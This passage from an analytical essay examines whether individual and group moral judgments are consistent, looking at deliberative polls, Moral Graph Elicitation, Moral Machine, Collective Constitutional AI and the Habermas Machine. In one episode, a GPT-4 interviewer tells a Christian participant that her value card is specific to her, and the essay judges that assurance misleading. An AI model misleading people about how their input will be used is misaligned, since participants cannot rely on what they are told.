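These figures represent more inconsistency than they seem to. Someone who answered a question ten times by tossing a coin would usually choose one patient more often than the other by chance, and so would depart from their "usual" answer about 38 per cent of the time, not 50. On the least stable question, the participants were therefore on average about halfway between perfect consistency and guessing.

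If each departure is an independent slip, the formula e(1 − e) predicts that between 6 and 16 per cent of triples of patients would look cyclic. The study could not test this because its participants did not compare the same three patients with one another.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each participant's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the participant gave each fact. A participant's models from two sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The 147 participants whose answers and models were both steadier than the median came to rely more on whichever fact mattered most to them. The 153 who were below the median on both measures took many facts into account throughout, but the weights they gave those facts shifted considerably from session to session. When the researchers trained AI models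 to predict individual participants' choices, one type of model was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the less steady group.

It is hard to say whether this is moral change or noise. Someone who comes to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what they really care about, or may be tired of answering questions about kidney patients. Keswani and colleagues accept that researchers can't tell which from choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons. But they argue that the instability was not just random, because people were less steady when they found a question difficult, considered more facts or took longer to answer. This argument is not very strong. A brief lapse of attention is more likely to change a close decision than an easy one, so random slips would produce much of the same pattern.

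There has been little other research of this kind. Boerstler and colleagues investigated how stable people's kidney decisions are earlier, in 2024, but each of their studies had fewer than 50 participants. Keswani and colleagues studied members of the public making imaginary decisions over a matter of days. Doctors might be more consistent, since they have had to settle on a policy, and anyone's values might change more over ten years than over two weeks.

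Why people's answers change matters to a hospital that wants to consult the public. If the answers vary at random, most of the variation will cancel out in a large survey. But if people tend to revise their views in the same direction after considering thirty or forty cases, a survey of first impressions could give a different majority from a survey of considered opinions, and the hospital would have to decide which to follow.

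### Whether "better than" has to be transitive

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that a cycle may not be a fault in someone's thinking, because the relation "better than" may not be transitive.

One of their arguments compares a year of agony with slightly milder pain that lasts far longer. The year of agony seems better, since the other pain is almost as bad and lasts so much longer. Likewise, the second pain seems better than a third that is slightly milder again and lasts far longer still. Continuing this way, we eventually reach a mild headache that lasts for an enormous length of time. Transitivity then implies that the year of agony is better than the headache, but most people would say that the headache is better. If all these judgments are correct, the pains form a cycle in which each is better than the next.

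The main reply is that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the outcome itself, not on what we compare it with. We can then give each outcome a fixed score, and one outcome is better than another if its score is higher. Since "higher than" is transitive for numbers, "better than" must be transitive too, so at least one of the judgments about pain must be wrong. A mistake is plausible because nobody can really imagine a headache that lasts a million years.

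Temkin agrees that fixed scores would guarantee transitivity, but he thinks the value of an outcome can depend on the alternative it is compared with. Muñoz accepts fixed scores for the sake of argument and shows that they do not guarantee transitivity. If a score consists of several numbers, such as one for each person the outcome affects, we still need a rule for comparing scores. A rule that counts how many of the numbers are higher can produce a cycle even though no score changes. Fixed scores therefore guarantee transitivity only if we can reduce goodness to a single number or compare the separate numbers in a way that cannot cycle, such as by adding them up.

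According to Muñoz, almost every philosopher who discusses the principle accepts that "better than" is transitive. He leaves open whether there is a believable rule that allows cycles. Many philosophers also point out that cyclic preferences can cost people money. Someone who has B, and who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, might pay a dollar to swap B for A, another to swap A for C and a third to get B back, ending up three dollars poorer. This is a good reason to avoid acting on cyclic preferences, but it doesn't prove that the judgments behind them are false.

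The dispute matters for an ethics committee trying to discover which principle is right. If the right ranking need not be transitive, the committee could be correct about all three comparisons in its cycle and still not know what to do.

### Individuals and groups on the same questions

To find out whether groups are less consistent than their members, we would need to count individual cycles and group cycles in the same set of answers. Nobody appears to have done this for moral questions. We can't use the election surveys for this comparison because they collected ratings, which never form a cycle within one person.

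The rates of cyclic triples in the gambling experiment (8.4 per cent) and among parties in the election surveys (0.06 per cent) do not show that individuals are much less consistent than groups, because the two figures measure different things. Psychologists chose gambles that were hard to compare, whereas voters usually see large differences between parties. The gambling figure also includes every careless answer, while careless answers tend to cancel out in a large survey. Suppose 1,001 people all rank three principles in the order A, B, C, but each has a 30 per cent chance of answering each pair wrongly. About 21 per cent of them will give cyclic answers, but all three majorities will almost certainly be right.

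A fairer comparison would ask the same people to compare three moral principles two at a time, and then ask them again a few weeks later. The second round would help separate real cycles from slips. If people slip with probability e on every pair, their two answers to a question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is twice the probability that slips will make a triple cyclic. So if 18 per cent of answers changed between rounds, we would expect slips to make about 9 per cent of triples cyclic. We would also expect fewer than 1 per cent of people to give the same cycle both times, so a much larger share would be good evidence of real cycles.

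Real cycles would affect a group differently from slips, because people who share a way of judging will tend to cycle in the same direction. If all 100 people on the hospital's panel used the five-year rule to choose between patients A, B and C, they would all prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any consistent ranking produced by a voting rule would then contradict every member on at least one comparison, so the members would have to reconsider how they judge patients before they voted.

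## What happens when people explain or discuss their values first

In most of the surveys and experiments so far, researchers recorded people's views without asking them to explain or discuss them first. Discussion might prevent cycles even if people still disagree about which option is best, because it could lead them to see the options as lying on one line. Majorities cannot cycle when everyone's ranking is single-peaked along that line, meaning that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

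The hospital committee's three members ranked three principles: treating the worst-off first (A), saving the most years of life (B) and holding a lottery (C). Their rankings were ABC, BCA and CAB. Suppose they talk and come to see the lottery as a halfway point between the other two principles. The first member, who had ranked the lottery last, notices that it gives the worst-off patients an equal chance, whereas saving the most years of life will often pass them over. She changes her ranking to ACB. Nobody now ranks C last, and it beats both A and B by two votes to one, although the members still have three different favourites.

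### Thirteen issues before and after discussion

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for this effect in nine Deliberative Polls. The organisers of a Deliberative Poll interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the original questions again at the end. Across the nine polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues, such as how Texas should meet its electricity demand and whether Australia should become a republic.

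For each issue, List and colleagues ordered the options along the line that made the most participants' rankings single-peaked, and recorded the share of participants whose rankings fit. The original hospital committee would score two-thirds, since whichever principle is in the middle, one member ranks it last. Two-thirds is also the lowest possible score for three options if nobody's ranking has ties, because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of the people. The minimum falls to one-third for four options and to two-fifteenths for five.

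| Kind of issue | Number of issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little public attention (electricity policies, sharing tax revenue between towns) | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Some attention (goals for the electricity supply) | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| A lot of attention (Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, a local airport) | 3 | 75% | 74% |
| All issues | 13 | 51% | 61% |

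The largest change, from 52 to 80 per cent, came when people in and around New Haven, Connecticut, discussed whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. The options were full local control, voluntary agreements, state incentives and a state requirement. These run from least to most compulsory, an order people may not have noticed until they talked about it. The average for the three issues with a lot of public attention hardly changed, perhaps because people had already discussed them at home and at work.

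List and colleagues explain the change by what they call meta-agreement, which means agreeing on what the question is about. Someone who knows little about energy may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. If everyone comes to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, they will put the three options in the same order, from cheapest to cleanest. Their rankings can then be single-peaked even if their favourites differ.

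This is different from agreeing on an answer; an index of how far people shared the same first choice fell on nine of the thirteen issues. It is also different from becoming less polarised, because a bitterly divided group can still have fully consistent majorities. In *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive*, Fishkin (2025) describes lower polarisation as one of the benefits of deliberation.

There is fairly good evidence that the discussion itself caused the change. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half revenue sharing. In both groups, rankings of the revenue-sharing options moved towards a single line mostly or entirely while people were discussing that subject. Learning also seems to matter. The share with single-peaked rankings rose by 15 percentage points among participants who did well on factual questions at the end, but by only 5 points among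 the rest. We would not expect such a difference if people had merely copied the rankings of politicians they liked.

On the three issues with a lot of public attention, the share rose by 8 points among the better-informed participants and fell by 11 among the others. In two of those cases, this was partly because the line that fitted the most people had changed, while many of the less informed kept rankings that fitted the old one. A discussion that introduces a new way of looking at a question can therefore leave a group divided between the new way and the old one.

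### Why the polls are weaker evidence than they seem

Part of the average rise may have little to do with seeing the options on a line. In one of the Texas polls, only 149 of the 232 participants had a single first choice among the electricity policies before the discussion, compared with 224 afterwards. List and colleagues require a single-peaked ranking to have one most preferred option, so people without one lower the score. If none of those people counted as single-peaked, the single-peaked share of people with a first choice fell from 63 to 58 per cent in that poll. The same calculation for all thirteen issues reduces the average rise from 10 percentage points to about 5. Someone indifferent among all the options adds nothing to a cycle, so this part of the rise does little to prevent one.

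All thirteen issues in the polls already had a Condorcet winner (counting ties in its favour) before the weekend, and all had one afterwards. List and colleagues simulated a million random profiles of three options and found that groups closer to single-peakedness were more likely to have a Condorcet winner. They conclude that discussion protects groups against cycles that might otherwise have occurred. This conclusion is reasonable, but the polls do not show discussion removing a cycle.

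Discussion had a much clearer effect on which option won. The Condorcet winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues. In Australia, the number of participants whose first choice was a president appointed by parliament rose from 69 to 209, and that option replaced a directly elected president as the winner. It did not become the winner among 227 people whom the organisers had interviewed but who did not attend. If a hospital consults the public, the answer will therefore probably depend on whether it asks before or after a discussion, even if the answers are internally consistent both times.

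The poll question that came closest to asking about values was about goals for the electricity supply. In one poll, the five goals included low costs, protecting the environment and meeting everyone's basic needs. Even after discussion, only 33 per cent of its participants had rankings that fitted the same line. Goals like these do not have an obvious order, and neither do the hospital's principles. People who agree that protecting the environment and meeting basic needs both matter may never agree that one of them lies between the other and low costs.

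Expecting people to accept one line may also require too much agreement. If one committee member sees drug rationing as a question about equality and another sees it as a question about medical benefit, they disagree about what the question is. Getting both to use the same line could require one of them to give up most of their view.

Rad and Roy's *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* uses computer simulations of people who revise their rankings after hearing one another's. When the simulated people are strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tends to create inconsistent majorities.

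The hospital committee illustrates how discussion might do this. Suppose the members begin by ranking the principles ABC, BCA and CBA, which gives a clear majority order of B, then C, then A. The first member then persuades the third that A is better than B, but the third still likes C best and so changes to CAB. The majority preferences now form the committee's original cycle. There would have been no cycle if the third member had adopted the first member's whole ranking, so partial persuasion can be worse for consistency than full persuasion or none.

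### From an interview to a moral graph

People can also explain their values without meeting one another. Klingefjord and colleagues had people do this in Moral Graph Elicitation, their method for finding out which values a chatbot such as ChatGPT should use when it answers difficult questions. Their 500 participants matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished in 15 minutes or less.

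Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old boy behave, because he spends all his time at the computer instead of doing his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021.

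Participants told a GPT-4 chatbot what ChatGPT should consider when answering. Many began with a rule or slogan like "abortion is murder". The chatbot then asked about a difficult decision they had made, or about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. These questions were meant to identify values in the philosopher Charles Taylor's sense, which are standards people use when choosing and care about for their own sake. For instance, someone choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second reflects a value.

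The chatbot wrote each value on a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The card for *Igniting Curiosity*, for example, lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest and opportunities to guide them towards their passions. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card. GPT-4 then merged cards that seemed to express the same value, which left 85 values.

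Next, GPT-4 looked for pairs in which one value might be a wiser version of the other and wrote a story about someone who moved between them. In one, the narrator believed discipline was the key to success but often felt exhausted and uninspired. A conversation about astronomy led to hours of happy research, and the narrator realised that curiosity could achieve more than discipline. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

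Klingefjord and colleagues say that one value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other value or balance it with other concerns. If most participants agreed that a person in a story had become wiser by moving from one value to another, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with each arrow applying in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

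The researchers argue that collecting people's reasons and contexts in this way could help with the impasses of social choice theory, because it provides much more information than votes. But each arrow still depends on a majority vote on one pair of values. If the hospital committee's members judged their three principles this way, and each thought the principles they ranked higher were wiser, the arrows would form the same cycle as before.

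### Ranking the values

Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A value gets a high score if many arrows point to it, especially from other high-scoring values. They compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know and then following the chain of recommendations.

The method is meant to let expertise rise in the ranking. *Informed Autonomy* was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, its rank improved under PageRank but got slightly worse when they counted direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value and one question.

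PageRank always produces scores, so a clear ranking does not show that the judgments behind it were consistent. Suppose participants judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C. If each judgment is an arrow pointing to the wiser value, the arrows form a circle and all three values get equal scores. Now add a fourth value with a single arrow, pointing to A. With PageRank's usual settings, A gets 33.3 per cent of the total score, B gets 32.0 and C gets 31.0. A now ranks first, even though participants judged B wiser than A.

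Even without a cycle, PageRank can rank a value above one that participants thought wiser. Suppose three values each have one arrow, pointing to X, and X has arrows to Y and Z. PageRank splits X's contribution between Y and Z, so X scores about 1.4 times as high as Y. As with the voting rules that always produce a winner, someone has to decide whether this is a fair way to combine the judgments.

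The researchers ignored the arrows in the trial's one small cycle, so it did not affect the ranking. They also left out the conflicts they could not resolve, about 4 per cent of the total. Afterwards, they showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. Of the participants, 89 per cent thought their own value's position was fair.

This is a high level of acceptance, especially since the questions were chosen to be divisive. But people judged only the part of the graph immediately around their own value, so their answers are weak evidence of whether the whole graph is consistent. They also had not used a chatbot trained on the graph. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial by the researchers' own organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, predicts that satisfaction will fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people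 dislike.

### How many cycles chance would produce

Finding only one cycle among 85 values is weak evidence of consistency, because 100 arrows connect at most 2.8 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs. Most sets of three values have one arrow or none, so they cannot form a cycle however inconsistent people are.

To see what chance would produce, suppose the arrows join 100 different pairs at random. There are 98,770 sets of three values, and the probability that all three pairs in a particular set have arrows is

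(100 × 99 × 98) / (3,570 × 3,569 × 3,568) ≈ 0.0000213.

Multiplying these gives about 2.1 complete triangles in the whole graph. If a coin toss decided each direction, a quarter of the triangles would be cyclic, as with one person's random answers, so we would expect about 0.5 cycles of three values. Similar calculations give about 0.8 cycles of four or five values. Coin tossing would produce about one small cycle on average, which is what the researchers found.

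The real arrows were probably not spread so evenly, because GPT-4 grouped related values before it wrote the stories. If the arrows bunched together, there would be more triangles and so more opportunities for cycles:

| Where the 100 arrows fall | Expected triangles | Expected cyclic triangles with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Between any of the 85 values | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Only within three groups of 28 or 29 values | 6.3 | 1.6 |
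| Only within 17 groups of five values | 34 | 8.5 |

A single cycle would be good evidence that the judgments fit together in the last case, but no evidence in the first. The number of cycles therefore means little until we know how many triangles the graph contains. The institute has published the graph, so anyone can count its triangles and divide by four to better estimate how many cycles would arise by chance.

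If the researchers removed any cycles before counting them, the low count is partly a result of their own rules. *OpenAI x DFT* describes a stricter rule than the later paper's simple majority. The researchers dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too mixed. They also drew no arrows where there would be cycles. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, they dropped two because people disagreed about the direction. The later paper reports 100 arrows and a cycle, so the researchers seem to have changed the rules or the data between the two accounts.

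### Whose consistency the trial measured

Even if the graph turns out to have many triangles and only one cycle, the consistency might not come from the participants. GPT-4 chose which pairs of values to compare and wrote each story to make the change sound like a gain in wisdom. Participants could disagree, but the story gave them a vivid reason to agree without a comparable reason to disagree.

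A skilled writer could easily reverse the story about discipline. The narrator could chase one interest after another, finish nothing and feel ashamed, until a patient music teacher showed them that an hour of daily practice gave more freedom than following their moods. Many people might agree that this narrator had become wiser too.

If GPT-4 consistently prefers some kinds of values to others, such as open-ended encouragement to firm rules, its stories will tend to favor those values. People who said yes to every story would then produce a graph with hardly any cycles. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could bias the method and that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could find out by writing equally good stories in both directions and showing them to different participants. If majorities approved of both, the direction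 of the arrow would depend on which story people were shown.

Each arrow also has few votes. Five hundred people judging three stories each make 1,500 judgments, or at most 15 per arrow on average. If the public were evenly divided about a pair of values, a sample of 15 could easily produce a majority of nine or ten.

### Where the disagreements went

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many apparent conflicts of values come from slogans or from people thinking of different situations. When a real conflict remains, they argue, one can often find a third value that both sides consider wiser than their own. *OpenAI x DFT* describes cases in which a Republican and a Democrat supported different values but agreed that a third was better than either.

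A value of this kind can make a cycle harmless, just as a widely preferred fourth principle would for the hospital committee. The trial's questions were well suited to finding such values because a chatbot's answer can do several things at once, whereas the hospital cannot give the same dose to two patients. One answer can encourage the girl to think for herself, help her find an older person she trusts and take her faith seriously.

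Participants were also deciding how a chatbot should respond to the girl, not whether abortion is wrong. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the chatbot's response despite their different views on abortion. That is useful for designing a chatbot, but it doesn't show that their moral disagreement about abortion was an illusion.

In at least one interview, the chatbot wrote a card that left out a real disagreement. A Christian participant began by saying the girl would be committing murder. The chatbot eventually offered her a card called *Religious Adherence*, under which ChatGPT would help users follow their own religious beliefs. She objected that this was right only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate hers. The chatbot told her the card was specific to her and would not guide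 conversations with all users. When it asked again whether the card was accurate, she said "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

The institute's goal was a single model for people of every ideology and culture, so this assurance was misleading. People's values conflict on questions such as whether a chatbot should support every religion equally, and the card does not show that she disagreed. One conversation is not enough to tell how often this happened. When the researchers asked participants about the merged cards, 95 per cent felt that the card represented them well, so most people seem to have been satisfied with the wording.

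Dividing judgments by context can hide conflicts in a similar way. Suppose participants think that reassurance is wiser than frankness when someone is in distress, and that frankness is wiser when someone has a decision to make. These arrows point in opposite directions but don't contradict each other, because they apply in different contexts. This is often sensible, since the right way to treat people depends on their situation. But the girl in the first question is probably in distress and also has a decision to make, so the chatbot needs a way to choose between the contexts. If a language model makes that choice, it determines whether she gets reassurance or frankness, a question that participants appeared to have settled.

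The researchers admit that some disputes may have no balancing value, particularly those about power in which one side must lose for the other to win. They expect such disputes to appear as cycles in the graph, and say that their method cannot resolve them. They suggest training separate models for different people or using another method, such as voting. Separate models might work for chatbots, but a hospital needs one policy for its doses, and voting on that policy would bring back the committee's problem.

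### What a stronger test would need

The institute's first report proposed a graph based on 100 questions instead of three, with participants from around the world. In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues said they were already training a model on a new, larger graph. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a grant whose next step was to generate synthetic data, and the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress. If a language model supplies the judgments in that graph, a lack of cycles would mainly be evidence of the model's consistency.

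A larger graph of human judgments would not necessarily be a better test of consistency. If the number of values grows faster than the number of arrows between them, there will be even fewer complete triangles to check.

Researchers could run a much stronger test with the same 1,500 judgments by using only 15 values, all in the same context. These form 105 pairs, so each pair could have about 14 votes. Every set of three values would form a complete triangle, giving 455 triangles, and about 114 of them would be cyclic if the directions were random. For each pair, half the participants could read a story favouring one value, and half a story favouring the other. Finding only a few cycles would then be strong evidence that the group's judgments about which values are wiser are consistent with each other.

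## Systems that average many people's moral choices

A moral graph can contain cycles, so finding few of them is at least some evidence of consistency. Other AI systems turn people's moral choices into scores before combining them, so their results can never contain a cycle. We therefore can't infer from a clear ranking in such a system whether majority votes among the same people would have produced a cycle.

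### A car without brakes

Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one dilemma, the car can kill either a group of pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a doctor and a cat, or its own passengers, including an elderly man and a girl. Each session has 13 dilemmas with two possible outcomes each.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could choose for the car. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of them are children, athletes or dogs. The system then works in three steps:

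1. It estimates how much weight each person gives each feature. Adding up the weighted features gives that person's utility for an outcome.
2. It averages everyone's weights to make a single model of society.
3. When the car faces a dilemma, it uses the average model to work out how society would rank the outcomes, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

The system averages the weights in advance because a car about to crash has no time to consult 1.3 million models.

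The individual models allow for some randomness. If outcome x has a utility u(x) for someone and outcome z has a utility u(z), the probability that they choose x is

P(x over z) = Φ(u(x) − u(z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0 means a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 means 84 per cent and a gap of 2 means 98 per cent.

The size of someone's utilities therefore depends on how steadily they choose. A person who picks the same side of a dilemma 98 per cent of the time has a utility gap about three times as large as a person who picks the other side 75 per cent of the time, and therefore about three times as much influence on the average. Averaging these models adds up people's utilities using steadiness as the measure of strength, which seems a poor measure of moral conviction. Someone who hesitates because they take both groups of victims seriously will count for less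 than someone who always spares the young without hesitating.

### Why the average model cannot cycle

Suppose three people have these utilities for three possible crashes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

Their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, the same as the hospital committee's, so their majorities form a cycle. But the average model ranks the crashes A, B, C. It also implies that about 75 per cent of society prefers A to C, because the gap between them is 0.67. In fact persons 2 and 3 would each choose C over A 98 per cent of the time, so only about 35 per cent of the three people's choices would favour A.

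The voters in the final step are imaginary. They all share the average weights and differ only by chance. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that such voters hardly need a voting rule. Their proof uses swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. With three options, ABC must be at least as common as BAC, ACB as common as BCA, and CAB as common as CBA. Adding these together shows that at least half the voters prefer A to B, so swap-dominance is a stronger condition than winning a majority.

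No option swap-dominates any other in the committee's profile. A does not swap-dominate B, because one member ranks the options BCA and nobody ranks them ACB. B does not swap-dominate A either, because one member ranks them ABC and nobody ranks them BAC. The same is true of the other two pairs.

Among the imaginary voters, however, the option with the higher average utility always swap-dominates the other, because the random part of the model affects every option equally. Majorities therefore follow the order of average utility and cannot cycle. Noothigattu and colleagues also show that any rule will choose the option with the highest average utility, or at least put it in a tie for first place, if the rule treats all voters and all options equally and never penalises an option for gaining support. Plurality, the Borda count and minimax all meet these conditions, so the choice among them,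 which can matter so much in a cycle, makes no difference here.

This theorem applies to the average model, not to the 1.3 million people themselves. The researchers suggest that a mixture of several models might represent society more accurately than a single average, but note that their theory would not cover such a mixture. If each of three camps had its own model, the cycle in the table could return.

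### A limit on hidden cycles

To see how much the averaging loses, Noothigattu and colleagues sampled rankings from the models of individual people, applied the Borda count, and compared the winner with the average model's choice in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when the dilemmas had two outcomes and 95.1 per cent when they had ten. The result for two outcomes limits how common cycles can be, although the test did not search for them, since the Borda count always produces an order.

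With two outcomes, the Borda count is a majority vote. The average model's order contains no cycles, so if majority votes on three outcomes form a cycle, they must differ from that order on at least one of the three pairs. Majority votes differ from it on 1.8 per cent of pairs, so at most 5.4 per cent of triples can form cycles, assuming that the triples come from the same kind of dilemma as the pairs. The true rate is probably much lower, because majority votes are most likely to differ from the model's order on two outcomes that are next to each other in it, and reversing two neighbours doesn't create a cycle.

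However, the limit applies to models of people, and these may be inaccurate. The system had to estimate 23 weights from about 14 answers per person, so many different sets of weights would fit the same answers. In a simulation with only ten features and 30 answers per person, the estimated models produced the same winner as the true ones 84.3 per cent of the time. A weighted sum also always gives a consistent ranking, so it cannot represent the cyclic preferences that someone might have if they followed a threshold like the doctor's five-year rule.

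### Misreporting to influence an average

Averaging also gives people a reason to misreport their weights. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this with a population split into a majority and a minority, each with identical members. People submit their weights directly, as vectors that must all have the same magnitude. Nobody can gain influence by multiplying all their weights by ten, but they can exaggerate by changing the balance between the weights.

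We can draw each group's weights as an arrow. The groups agree in every case if their arrows point the same way, in half of all cases if the arrows are at right angles, and in no cases if they point in opposite directions. Suppose 70 per cent of people care only about saving the most lives and 30 per cent care only about sparing pedestrians. The majority's weights are (1, 0) and the minority's are (0, 1), so the average is (0.7, 0.3).

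If both groups are honest and dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, the outcome matches the minority's choice in 26 per cent of the cases where the groups disagree, slightly less than the minority's share of the population. This figure falls as the groups' values move further apart, to about 13 per cent when their arrows are 150 degrees apart.

The majority can do better by reporting (0.90, −0.43), in effect claiming that it would rather the car hit pedestrians. The average becomes (0.63, 0), exactly the balance the majority wants, so the minority has no influence. The minority cannot do better by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome like this, the majority wins every disputed case. If the groups are similar in size and strongly opposed, there is no stable outcome, and each group always has a reason to change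 its report in response to the other's. For a 45 per cent minority, there is no stable outcome when the arrows are at least 125 degrees apart.

For the 70 and 30 per cent groups, the possible methods give very different results:

| Method | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | 0% |
| Averaging honest reports | 26% |
| Averaging strategic reports | 0% |
| Taking the median of each weight | 0% |
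| Using the weights of one person drawn at random | 30% on average |

Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to misreport in this setting, but it always selects the majority's weight. Drawing one person at random and using their weights also removes the incentive, and it gives each group a chance of being chosen in proportion to its size, but one stranger's opinions would then govern every car. If the manufacturer drew a new person for each crash, whether a pedestrian lived would depend on the draw. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that any rule that removes the incentive to misreport must have some serious drawback.

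Visitors to Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, since the site was originally meant to study how people make such decisions. People who knew that their answers would steer real cars might answer differently. They could also gain influence by answering with perfect consistency, because the fitted models have no fixed length and such answers produce larger weights. This analysis excludes that possibility.

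### Statements that most groups accept

Collective Constitutional AI asks people about general principles instead of individual cases. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used it to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults, who voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderation reduced the list to 275 statements, mainly by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that a constitution could not satisfy.

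Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. If 98 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other agree, the statement scores 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69. If 86 per cent of both groups agree, it scores 0.74. The second statement ranks higher even if the first group is twice as large, which would give the first statement more supporters overall. The final constitution used statements that scored at least 0.723. This score gives a small group more power to keep a statement out than a simple majority vote would, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper, presents the process as a kind of majority rule.

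No cycle could appear, because nobody compared one statement with another and each statement has a single score. The selected statements could still contradict one another in principle, because the method scores each one separately and does not check whether they fit together. The high cut-off gives some protection, since each selected statement needs acceptance from at least 72.3 per cent of each group. If everyone had voted on every statement, at least 17 per cent of people would have accepted all of any three selected statements. Three statements that a consistent person accepts cannot contradict one another, so a contradiction would need at least four.

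Even consistent principles can conflict in a particular case. When a novelist asks an AI for a racist character's dialogue, the principle that it should be as helpful as possible conflicts with the principle that it should avoid offensive content. Huang and colleagues considered giving principles with broader support more weight in training, but did not. The votes therefore show which principles people accept but not which they would put first, so the trained model has to resolve such conflicts some other way.

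### Rankings of drafts

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine collects rankings. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A simulated election used the predicted rankings to choose the best drafts. The members then ranked those drafts themselves, criticised the winner and ranked a revised set.

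According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, both the real and the simulated elections use Schulze's method, partly because adding near-copies of an option neither helps nor hurts the position they share. This is sensible because a language model can easily write five versions of the same compromise and only one of a rival position.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, although the mediators were not professionals. Across the three main experiments, they preferred the revised statements to the initial ones about two-thirds of the time. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, but had a weight of 36 per cent in the revised statements.

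These elections could have produced cycles, but Tessler and colleagues report people's ratings and preferences, not how often cycles occurred. If five people ranked four drafts at random, about 14 per cent of elections would have no Condorcet winner. The real figure is probably lower, since the drafts were meant to appeal to everyone and some were presumably better written than others. Researchers could probably measure the rate, because the main experiments had 1,047 rounds of two elections each and the developers have published their training data.

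If the three leading drafts form a cycle in this five-member group, Schulze's method produces a tie, and the result depends on how the software breaks it. Each member can support at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the three majorities can total at most ten votes. Each majority needs at least three votes, so they must be 3, 3 and 3, or 4, 3 and 3. Either way, at least two majorities tie for weakest, which leaves no single weakest majority to overrule.

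The language model has a larger influence on the result when it writes the options. In one discussion of compulsory voting described in the LessWrong explainer, the winning statement proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion, an idea none of the participants had suggested. They may well have been glad of it, but they could vote only on ideas that appeared in a draft. Tessler and colleagues looked for political bias in the statements and found no evidence that it explained how people's views changed. This is reassuring for the questions they tested, but it doesn't show that a different model would have offered the same compromises.

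### Acting only where people agree

An AI could also avoid cycles by acting only on wishes that people share. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, proposed a version of this in 2004 called coherent extrapolated volition. A very capable AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act only where these idealised wishes strongly agreed and met no strong opposition, though they would not have to be unanimous.

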